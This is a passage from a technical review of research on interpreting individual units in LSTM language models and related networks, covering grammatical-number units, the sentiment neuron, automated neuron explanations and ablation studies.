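A score can avoid the list by measuring how similar a unit's preferred inputs are to one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for images. A second network measures the similarity of every pair of images, and the score gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. In a test with 1,000 questions, people saw the top images for two units and chose the more focused set. They agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two units' scores were far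 apart and only 55.7% when they were within 0.1 of each other.

For text, the result would depend heavily on the network that measures similarity. If that network compares passages by topic, a unit that tracks quotations will score badly, because dialogue in a novel covers many topics.

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, took a different approach, treating each LSTM unit as an engineer would treat an unknown circuit. They isolated a unit with its own input and recurrent weights and fed it two simple signals, a step from 0 to 1 and a sine wave. From the unit's output they calculated five numbers:

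| Signal | Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Settling time | How quickly the output gets close to its final value |
| Step | Change in output | How strongly the unit responds, and in which direction |
| Sine wave | Amplitude | How far the output swings |
| Sine wave | Frequency | Whether the output keeps the rhythm of the input |
| Sine wave | Correlation | Whether the output rises and falls with the input |

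The method doesn't require a list of concepts, so it can be used where nobody could write one. Hasani and colleagues applied it to LSTMs that classified handwritten digits, forecast share prices and carbon dioxide levels, and predicted protein structure. In a 64-unit LSTM that processed digits pixel by pixel, units with short settling times reacted almost immediately to changes in the input, while those with long settling times reacted later. Hasani and colleagues also removed units one at a time to check whether the size of a unit's response predicted its effect on accuracy.

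The five numbers describe how a unit behaves, and they can be computed for every unit, whether or not anyone can name what it follows. For the hand-built quotation unit, a step to 1 amounts to an unbroken row of quotation marks, so the unit would switch between on and off at every step and never settle. An engineer would call it an oscillator. The five numbers would not reveal that it keeps track of quotations, because it does that by holding its value through the ordinary characters between quotation marks. Isolating a unit also removes the influence of all the other units on its gates.

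A count that uses a fixed gap in activity as its cutoff may depend on the size of the layer. When Hasani and colleagues trained larger LSTMs on the same data, the amplitude of the average unit's response fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of units. If activity on real inputs shrinks in the same way, a wide layer will have fewer units above a fixed gap of 0.1, even if its units are just as selective. AUC avoids this problem because it stays the same when a unit's activity is rescaled.

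### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can also propose descriptions that nobody put on a list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller transformer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the procedure. GPT-4 received passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation and a passage, it predicted the neuron's activity on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity:

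```
score = corr(predicted activity, real activity)
```

OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. It reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and that explanations improved when the model writing them was more capable. A low score in this work might therefore reflect the explainer's limits rather than how interpretable the neuron is.

High scores are not fully reliable either, because a few very strong activations can dominate a correlation. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 on 10 tokens, 1 on 200 tokens and 0 on the remaining 790. An explanation that predicts the 10 strong activations perfectly and 0 everywhere else misses 95% of the tokens on which the unit is active, but still has a correlation of 0.93 with the unit's activations.

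*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited these explanations on GPT-2 XL. It took the 0.6% of neurons whose explanations GPT-4 rated highest, about 1,800 neurons, and treated each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron would be active. The precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations did not happen. If even the best-rated explanations are this imprecise, a count of neurons above some score would include many that a person would not accept as explained.

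Since then, researchers have mostly kept the method and changed what they apply it to. Templeton and colleagues used a similar procedure for sparse autoencoder features in Claude, and the 2024 pipeline for "millions of features" focuses on making the process efficient enough for very large models. More recent work, such as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examines the scores themselves. The method would be easy to apply to an LSTM, since it requires only passages of text and a record of each unit's activity. With 512 units instead of 307,200, people could also check every explanation.

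### Chance matches and small samples

Testing many units against many concepts produces some matches by chance. Testing 1,000 units against 200 concepts takes 200,000 comparisons. If every unit were unrelated to every concept, a significance level of 0.05 would yield about 10,000 chance matches, or 10 per unit, and virtually all the units would appear to track at least one concept. A level of 0.001 would still yield about 200 matches. If the comparisons are independent, these would be spread over about 180 units, or 18% of the total, which is higher than the published figures for LSTM language models. A level of 0.05/200,000 would reduce the expected number of chance matches to 0.05.

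A unit can pass such a strict significance level without being interpretable. With 1,000 independent occurrences of a feature, a unit with an AUC of 0.55 would pass, although it would be nearly useless for recognising that feature. A count of interpretable units should therefore require a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance.

Text creates another difficulty, because neighbouring characters are not independent. A feature may be present for 1,000 characters but only in five passages, and a slow unit may hold roughly one value throughout each. Suppose the rest of the text is long enough to show the unit's usual range of values. For m passages, the probability that an unrelated unit reaches an AUC of at least 1 − e is then

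```
(m e)^m / m!        for m e ≤ 1
```

For five passages and an AUC of 0.9, the probability of a chance hit is about 0.00026 per comparison. Over 200,000 comparisons, that gives around 52 chance hits, plus around 52 more for units that switch off. With ten passages, the expected number falls to 0.06. So the number of separate passages matters much more than the number of characters.

A simple way to estimate from real data how many units would pass a test by chance is to shift the labels along the text by a random distance, score the units again, and repeat this many times. Each shift breaks any real link between units and features but preserves the length of the passages and how slowly the units' activations change. Very strict tests hardly need this step. In the networks of *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, each class had 50 of 500 inputs,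 and the probability that 50 given inputs would all rank above the other 450 by chance is below 1 in 10^69.

Examining only some of the units adds sampling error. If 5 units in a random sample of 100 pass, the usual 95% interval for the true share is

```
(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

If 5 of 100 sampled units are interpretable, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, or 11 to 57 units in a layer of 512. Estimating the share to within one percentage point would require about 1,800 units, more than most LSTM layers have, so it makes more sense to score the whole layer.

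The number of interpretable units would still vary between training runs. In five repeat runs by Bowers and colleagues, the number of letter units had a standard deviation of 3.35. Their original count of 33 was almost three standard deviations above the average of those runs.

### The published shares side by side

| Source | Units examined | Rule | Units that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Not stated (language models) | Pattern seen in coloured text | About 5% |
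| Kementchedjhieva and Lopez | 256 in an LSTM language model | Pattern seen in five contexts | 40 (16%) |
| Bowers and colleagues | 200 in a recurrent network without gates | Gap above 0.1 for one of 30 letters | 33 (16.5%) |
| Bowers and colleagues | The same 200 | Gap above 0.5 | 14 (7%) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | 96 channels in a Sokoban network | Label assigned by hand | 75 (78%) |

Only the first two rows concern LSTM language models, and each relies on a single research team's judgement of what looks meaningful. The threefold difference between them could come from the models, the texts or the people judging.

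The letter counts follow an explicit rule, but the rule covers only a few patterns. A unit that responded to any of three letters, or to a word's position in the list, would have failed however clear its behaviour was. A single word out of place can also disqualify a unit. Most of the Sokoban channels would probably fail by that standard too, because the activity of the box channels has an average correlation of only 0.66 with what their labels predict.

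Hand labels have the opposite weakness, because they have no clear cutoff. Taufeeque and colleagues left 21 channels without a label, but their notes on these include guesses such as "some box-left-moves?" and "very very faint horizontal moves". A more generous researcher might have counted a few of them as interpretable. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared their hand labels with the automatic rule they used on their other networks. For channels that follow the boxes or the player, the F1 score was 73.7%. If both methods picked 38 channels, as their lists suggest, they agreed on 28, so about a quarter of the channels each method picked were not picked by the other.

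No study has applied the same rule to both a Sokoban network and a language model, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Sokoban network is 15 times as interpretable. Some of the difference is probably real, because it is so large.

### A count that other researchers could compare

To get a comparable count, a researcher would take several LSTMs trained on the same text from different random starts and record c and h for every unit on two new texts. Before looking at any unit, the researcher would fix a list of several hundred features, including quotations, brackets, position in the line, word endings, parts of speech and the most common letter sequences. Letter sequences matter because people rarely think to name spelling patterns.

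A program would use the first text to find the feature each unit tracks best, whether by switching on or off, and the threshold that gives the highest IoU. It would use the second text to calculate the AUC, and the IoU at that threshold. Together, these scores would identify units that rank inputs well but are usually wrong when they switch on. The program would repeat the procedure with shifted labels and with an untrained LSTM. The untrained LSTM is a necessary comparison because any unit that receives the current character can follow some features without having learned anything.

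The researcher would publish the share of interpretable units at every cutoff instead of choosing one. Readers could then see whether a layer has a few excellent units and many poor ones, or whether its units range smoothly from poor to excellent, which would make any single cutoff arbitrary.

Units that match nothing on the list would get a second test. A person or a language model would describe each unit using passages from across its whole range of activity, not just the strongest. Someone who had not seen those passages would then use the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. The test would also include units from the untrained LSTM, without revealing which they were, to measure how often people find a convincing pattern that training did not produce.

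The same steps would work for Sokoban, with board squares in place of characters and moves in place of letter sequences. The lists would still differ, so the researcher should also report how the share changes as the list grows. If the share levels off after 100 features and stays low for the next 300, the remaining units probably do not follow single features of the kind on the list. If it is still rising at the end, a low share is better evidence that the list is incomplete than that the units resist interpretation.

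## Grammatical number: one feature with a local and a distributed code

A researcher can pick one feature and look for every unit that carries it, instead of counting interpretable units. The most thorough search of this kind in an LSTM concerns grammatical number, whether a noun is singular or plural. An English verb has to agree with its subject in number, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to retain the fact that "boys" is plural after reading the singular noun "car" to get the verb right.

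*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) made subject-verb agreement a standard test for LSTMs. The network reads a sentence up to the verb and is correct if it gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time.

### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used this test to find where a network stores grammatical number. They studied a language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, with no special training on agreement. The model has two layers of 650 units. Lakretz and colleagues wrote templates for seven kinds of sentence and generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then fixed each of the 1,300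 units at zero in turn and repeated the tests.

Two units in the second layer stood out. In this table, "small" means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points:

| Words before the verb | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | small |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | small | 54.2% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | small |
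| the boy near the car | 99.2% | small | small |
| the boys | 100% | small | small |
| the boy | 100% | small | small |

Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural and singular units. Removing any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance. When the verb came right after the subject, or after one or two adverbs, removing any single unit did little harm.

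With 600 sentences, random variation around 50% is about two points, far too little to explain drops of 44 and 33 points. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their main findings in versions of the model with different random initializations and settings.

On sentences taken from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Someone who used only real text could have missed the singular unit, because such text mixes hard sentences with many easy ones.

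### How a number unit keeps its value

A unit can hold the subject's number if its gates treat the subject differently from later nouns. The values below are simplified, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues observed in the plural unit. The last column shows what the unit would store if its gates responded to "car" as they do to "boys":

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Stored value | Stored value without protection |
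|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

At "boys", the unit replaces its old value. Both gates then reverse, so nothing about "car" enters the unit. The output gate has to be open at "car" because the network predicts the verb there. If the other two gates did not reverse, the unit would hold the number of the latest noun, and the network would favour "greets".

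The plural unit's input gate opens for plural subjects, and the singular unit's opens for singular ones. Both units store their number as a negative value. Their weights to the matching verb forms are also negative, so the product is positive and raises the probability of those forms.

Unlike in the simple scheme, the measured input gate stayed partly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun carries the number. The partly open gate may also explain why the singular unit's stored value fell below −1, which a single candidate value can't produce after the forget gate has cleared the unit.

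### The unit that controls the gates

The number units work only if something sets their gates at the right moments. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that track sentence structure. They labelled each word with its depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth reaches 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth usually increases with position in the sentence, so they sampled words to remove this correlation.

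A linear regression on all the hidden units predicted depth well (R² = 0.85 on new sentences). Lakretz and colleagues use the term "syntax units" for a small group of units with unusually large regression weights. Removing this group lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun. The drop was significantly larger than for random groups of the same size in four of five tests, and narrowly missed significance in the fifth (p = 0.052).

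One of them, unit 1150, was easy to read. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. It also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units. This table gives the strength of each connection in standard deviations from the average incoming weight:

| From unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
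|---|---|---|
| Plural unit (776) | +8.1 | −16.2 |
| Singular unit (988) | +11.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they keep the number they have stored. After the verb, its activity turns negative and the same weights have the opposite effect, so the number units can drop the old number and take in a new one.

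The other syntax units had no easily interpretable pattern of activity over time and no clear connections to the number units. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that they have other functions, syntactic or not. The regression found a group of units that helps with agreement, but looking at their activity explained only one.

### Number without the number units

The network still handled the easy sentences after any single unit was removed, so it had to carry number somewhere else as well. To find where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activity of the whole network except the two number units. They trained it on activity from when the network read the subject and tested it at every later word, using sentences in which the two nouns differed in number.

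The classifier did well until the second noun, where its AUC fell to zero because the pattern that had indicated the number of "boys" now indicated the number of "car".

This shows that later nouns overwrite the original pattern, but the rest of the network may still encode the subject's number. A new classifier, trained at the later word on all four combinations of singular and plural, might find it along a different direction. Any such remaining information is of little use for choosing the verb, because accuracy on the hard sentences falls to about chance when the unit for the subject's number is removed.

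Lakretz and colleagues also identified ten short-range units in the second layer. Each distinguished singular from plural subjects with an AUC above 0.9, then switched to encoding the number of the intervening noun. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did (p < 0.01, based on 1,000 random removals). Removing the ten together with the two number units also lowered accuracy more than removing twelve random units.

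Lakretz and colleagues describe this second code as more distributed, which is true compared with one unit for each number. But each of the ten short-range units is fairly readable on its own, so they could also count as redundant local units. In a fully distributed code, each unit would also help represent many other features, and nobody has checked whether these units do.

The two codes can conflict. The number units almost always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units, which follow the latest noun, cause these errors.

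### Other methods on the same network

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) found the same two units without removing any. They calculated how strongly the subject's number affects the score of the correct verb, then divided this influence among all the routes through the network's gates and stored values. For sentences such as "the boy near the cars", one of 6,946 routes carried 10% of the positive influence. That route passed through the stored values of the second layer, where units 776 and 988 contributed the most.

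However, Lu and colleagues found that both units matter for singular and plural subjects, even when the verb immediately follows the subject. They suggest that removing units gave different results because it sets them to zero, which may not be a neutral value for number. Redundancy could also explain the result for easy sentences, since the network may use a unit it doesn't need.

Lu and colleagues also blocked routes through the network by fixing parts of it at their average values. Blocking the subject's main route reduced accuracy on sentences with "near the car" or "near the cars" from 87% to 51%. Blocking the same route for the intervening noun raised accuracy from 87% to 93%, so that noun interferes along the route the subject uses. When only the subject's main route was left, accuracy was 70%, so the network also needs some of the many weaker routes.

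Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, studied the network's second layer without choosing a feature in advance. They gave the network the same passage after different beginnings and measured how many words it took for the difference in each unit's activity to halve. It took about 3 words for the number units and 7 for unit 1150. The short time for the number units makes sense because the shared passage started a new clause after ", and", where the number of a new subject would soon replace the old one.

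About 70% of the units had timescales below 3 words, and about 13% had timescales above 7 words. Chien and colleagues state that almost all the units with long timescales have no known function. Unit 1150 had more strong connections to other units' gates than any other unit, so it probably does more than control the two number units.

### Twenty Italian models

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search in Italian for *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They used an Italian model of the same design and trained 19 more from different random starts. They ranked the units in each model by how much damage removing each one caused, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

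With a plural subject and a singular intervening noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals, and every model reached chance after fewer than four. After more removals, average accuracy fell to about 10%. The models had learned to default to singular verbs, so without information about the subject they were usually wrong when it was plural. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) had already reported such defaults in the English model.

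The English network had one essential unit for each grammatical number, but the Italian models did not all follow this pattern. In the original Italian model, the most important unit, 815, stored plural as a positive value and singular as a negative one. Removing it lowered accuracy for plural subjects from 94% to 75%, still well above chance. Removing a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the 20 models, so the English network's arrangement seems unusual.

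Even so, in 19 of the 20 models, the top unit's gates stored and protected the subject's number in the same way. The original Italian model also had ten short-range units. Gender had a similar code in all 20 models, and average accuracy fell to 56% and 52% in the two hard conditions after three removals.

### Two numbers at once

If only a few units can keep a subject's grammatical number intact, the network should make errors on sentences that require it to remember two numbers at once. In "the son that the girls next to the father love avoids", for example, it must remember that "son" is singular and "girls" is plural until it reaches their verbs. Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the number units would be occupied by the outer subject, "son", and that the network would fail on the inner verb, "love".

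The Italian models confirmed this. When the two subjects differed in number, the models did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually because they made it agree with the outer subject. They did better than chance on the outer verb, although it is further from its subject. Without "next to the father", they also did better than chance on the inner verb, presumably because the short-range units were enough. When one clause followed the other instead of being nested inside it, the models made almost no errors.

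Lakretz and colleagues then tested 61 Italian speakers, who read sentences one word at a time and reported any errors. When a sentence's two grammatical subjects differed in number, people also missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But they stayed slightly above chance even on the hardest sentences (p = 0.028), and lengthening the inner clause made no significant difference.

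The network's failure is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers predicted it from the way the units work. But other mechanisms can produce the same failure, since it also occurs in transformers, which have no LSTM gates. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four GPT-2 models on English versions of the sentences. The models made few errors on the inner verb until the inner clause was three words longer, with a phrase such as "near the cabinet". They then did worse than chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural.

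A single unit can also store the grammatical number of several nouns. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained small LSTMs, with at most 32 units per layer, on an artificial language with deeply nested sentences. In the network they examined most closely, removing any single unit did little damage to agreement on the innermost verb, which again suggests a redundant short-range code. Agreement on the outer verbs depended heavily on unit 23 when the noun was singular.

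Unit 23 stored the grammatical number of three nouns at once, at different scales, much like an onion code. Each noun's number became easy to read just before the network needed it. The unit is essential and carries features that have names, but colouring text by its activity would probably confuse a reader. A local code therefore doesn't guarantee a readable unit.

### Number in transformers

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) later looked for agreement units in seven transformer language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they picked the 1% of units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Removing these units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for a random 1%, but the average drop for individual models ranged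 from 0.8 to 20.9 points.

Different kinds of agreement shared more units with each other (15–23%) than with other phenomena (6–8%). A unit that helps a verb agree with its subject may therefore also help a determiner agree with its noun, as in "this book" and "these books". In these models, 1% is roughly 700 to 1,300 units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues fixed the 1% figure in advance, so their results don't show how few units a model needs for agreement.

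In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller group in Pythia-1b, a transformer with a billion parameters. The group consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between words. Fixing these parts at their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Giving them the values from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself.

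The attention head carries number along a single direction in its 256 dimensions. Pythia-1b thus uses a few neurons for number at one stage and a direction across many coordinates at the next. Yao and colleagues also found that the code changes during training. The model learned agreement in the first 2% of training with a relatively large group of neurons, a group that later shrank while accuracy stayed high. Most of the ten smaller models they studied followed the same pattern.

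If LSTMs develop in a similar way, a partly trained one might have a more distributed code for number than the network with units 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues left the timing to future work. Researchers could investigate it by repeating the removals on copies of an LSTM saved during training.

### From one feature to a whole layer

The number units support the storage argument from the first explanation more directly than quotation units do, because quotations differ from spelling patterns in many other ways. Here the local and distributed codes both represent number, and the main difference is whether the network has to preserve it past the next noun. Frequency is a poor explanation for why the codes differ, since every sentence of this kind has a subject with a number.

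In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues also speculate that the separate gates favour local codes for simple features. Nobody has tested this with shared gates, so the cause is still uncertain. But a network can have both a local code and a more distributed one for the same feature, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

The English network has two number units, ten short-range units and one readable syntax unit, which makes 13 interpretable units out of 1,300, or 1%. This is at most a rough lower bound, because Lakretz and colleagues searched only for number and sentence depth. The other 1,287 units could include many that track quotations, dates or topics.

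Even a search for hundreds of features would miss some readable units if it relied on single removals. None of the ten short-range units stood out when Lakretz and colleagues removed units one at a time, although all ten are readable. By contrast, removing the syntax units as a group hurt performance, but the activity of most of them followed no pattern that anyone could name.

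## Whether interpretable units matter more than the rest

An LSTM can depend heavily on an interpretable unit, as the number units show. If that were typical, a few interpretable units would account for most of what a network does, and the uninterpretable majority would matter less. Otherwise, researchers who concentrate on interpretable units may be studying a minor part of the network and drawing the wrong conclusions about the whole. Much of the debate has concerned one famous unit in a model of product reviews and experiments on image networks.

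### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. In this LSTM variant, the current character changes the weights that connect the previous hidden state to the gates. Training took about a month and used no labels for whether a review was favourable.

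Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to judge whether a review was positive or negative from the network's final cell state. They penalized the classifier for using many units, and it needed surprisingly few. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on one unit alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The researchers concluded that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

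The sentiment unit's value changes as the network processes text. OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), includes an example with the words "got lost in the film". The value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

Radford and colleagues also used the unit to control the network's text. Fixing the unit at 1 for every character produced favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced complaints. They printed a handful of random samples for each setting but didn't count how often the method worked. One of the negative samples starts with "Great little item" before the complaint. The samples are still good evidence that the unit influences what the network writes.

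It is less clear why sentiment gets its own unit. Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment helps to predict a review's text, and that an LSTM's entry-by-entry gates may encourage features to line up with units. The second suggestion resembles the storage argument from the first explanation.

### Sentiment without the sentiment unit

The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other units add little to the sentiment unit. They might still predict sentiment just as well by themselves, since they would add little if they carried the same information.

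Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, measured what the other units carry. They trained new classifiers on the same network's final state, with and without the sentiment unit, and tested them on four sets of reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
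| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. On every dataset, the other 4,095 units did better than the sentiment unit alone. The sentiment unit came closest to the full network's accuracy on IMDB, the dataset used for the original claim. On the other three, it was about 3 points less accurate than the full network.

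Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 random units. Most did better than the sentiment unit. Only about 2% of such random sets would include that unit, so its presence can't explain the result.

Units with almost no visible connection to sentiment could produce this result. Suppose each unit's values for positive and negative reviews follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. If the noise in n such units is independent, then

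```
accuracy of one unit    = Φ(d / 2)
accuracy of n combined  = Φ(√n d / 2)
```

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To match the sentiment unit's 88.5%, 100 units need a d of only 0.24 each. A unit like that is right 55% of the time by itself, and nobody who coloured text by it would connect it with sentiment. Real units share some of their noise, so they would need to be somewhat better than this.

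In their re-analysis, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs, but the LSTM still used it while reading. The other units receive its output at every step, so they may get some of their information about sentiment from it. Testing this would require holding the unit at a neutral value while the network reads, then training a classifier on the other units.

Donnelly and Roegiest also showed that the final state mostly reflects the end of a text. When they added the word "Wonderful" to every Stanford sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 92% to 52%. Averaging the state over the whole text prevented this drop, and accuracy was 89%. On IMDB, where the reviews are about ten times as long, it took ten added words to cause a similar drop.

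The sentiment unit reappears across training runs. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model and found another strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign, and they report that a reproduction by Nvidia had the same outcome. The sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary, so it could be expected to vary between runs even if training reliably produces such a unit. Sentiment therefore seems to resemble grammatical number in having both a clear local code and a distributed code in the same network.

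Transformers can represent sentiment differently. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small that carries sentiment between parts of the model. Several neurons add to this direction, and some are interpretable, including one that seems to respond to words like "however" when they follow something negative.

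### Selective units in image networks

The wider dispute began with image classifiers, so it is relevant to LSTMs mainly as history and by analogy. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used the class-mean difference to score each unit's selectivity for a class of images. They then fixed the unit at zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped.

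Selective units were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The early layers accounted for most of this correlation. The class-mean difference is a generous measure of selectivity, but mutual information gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, though they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for simpler features.

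Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides large losses on particular classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

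Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is an average across classes. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points. A unit whose removal lowered accuracy by 0.1 points in every class would look more important by that measure. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly but predicted the loss in the worst-hit class fairly well.

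Measuring the damage by the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates it somewhat. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit randomly turned 5% of them from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the worst-hit class would lose about 7 points by chance. The drops for beds and waterfalls are far larger. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions instead of units, and this did less harm to the worst-hit class.

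An LSTM language model has no classes of this kind, but a unit can matter much more in some contexts than in others. Removing the plural unit, for example, mattered only for plural subjects with another noun before the verb. Suppose removing a quotation unit raised the prediction error by 2 bits at every closing quotation mark, and those marks were 0.5% of the text. The average error would rise by only 0.01 bits per character, less than 1% of the 1.12 bits of Radford and colleagues' model. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the network hardly uses the unit.

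### Which units a translation network needs

Two studies of translation LSTMs instead began by ranking the units by a general measure of importance, then looked at what the top units do. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau (not the David Bau of Network Dissection), Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into one of five languages, and three copied the English. The researchers studied the 500 units in the top layer of each encoder, the part that reads the English sentence.

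They assumed that if a property matters for translation, several networks will learn it independently. Their simplest ranking therefore scores a unit by its best match in any other network:

```
score(i) = largest |correlation| between unit i and any unit in another network
```

A second ranking places a unit high only if it has a good match in every other network, and a third scores each unit by how well all the units of another network together predict it. A fourth, called SVCCA, ranks directions instead of units.

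To test the rankings on a network that translates into Spanish, Bau and colleagues set units to zero and measured BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing the top 50 units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points under each of the three unit rankings, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Removing just five well-chosen directions, found with SVCCA, lowered it by 15 points, about as much as removing the top 50 units. This supports the idea that much of the important information lies in combinations of units rather than in single units.

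Many of the top units were interpretable. Bau and colleagues found that, for six of the top ten units in the simplest ranking, either position in the sentence or the identity of the current word explained at least 77% of the unit's variance. A seventh, unit 221, marked the beginnings and insides of noun phrases with 79% accuracy. In 13 of the 15 translation networks, the unit that best detected text in brackets or quotation marks ranked among the top 40 or so of 500.

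These results suggest that important units are readable more often than the 5% figure implies. But Bau and colleagues didn't examine the bottom units in the same way, so the difference between the two groups is unknown. The simplest ranking may also favour local codes, because a unit has no single match in another network that spreads the same feature over many units.

Changing a unit was sometimes enough to change the translation. Bau and colleagues moved a unit beyond its average value for the property they wanted:

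```
new value = μ1 + β(μ1 − μ2)
```

Here μ1 is the unit's average activation for the desired property, μ2 is its average activation for the original one, and β sets the size of the adjustment. Adjusting one unit changed past tense to present in 67% of cases and present to past in 49%. Adjusting five units changed grammatical number in 37% of cases and gender in 21%. The researchers suspect that number and gender are more distributed than tense.

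In a companion study, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) compared ranking units by comparison between networks with ranking them by linguistic labels. For the second ranking, they trained a linear classifier to predict labels such as parts of speech and ranked the units by the size of their weights. Removing the top units from this ranking hurt translation less than removing the top units from the comparison between networks. It still hurt more than removing the bottom units, where removing 50 lowered the score by only 0.5 BLEU points. So the units most useful for predicting grammatical labels do matter to translation, but other units matter more.

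Dalvi and colleagues also tested how much the low-ranked units carry. They kept only the top or bottom 10% of units for identifying English parts of speech, first with the original classifier and then with a new one trained on those units:

| Classifier | All units | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the other units at zero | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% |
| Retrained on the remaining units | 93.5% | 89.1% | 80.6% |

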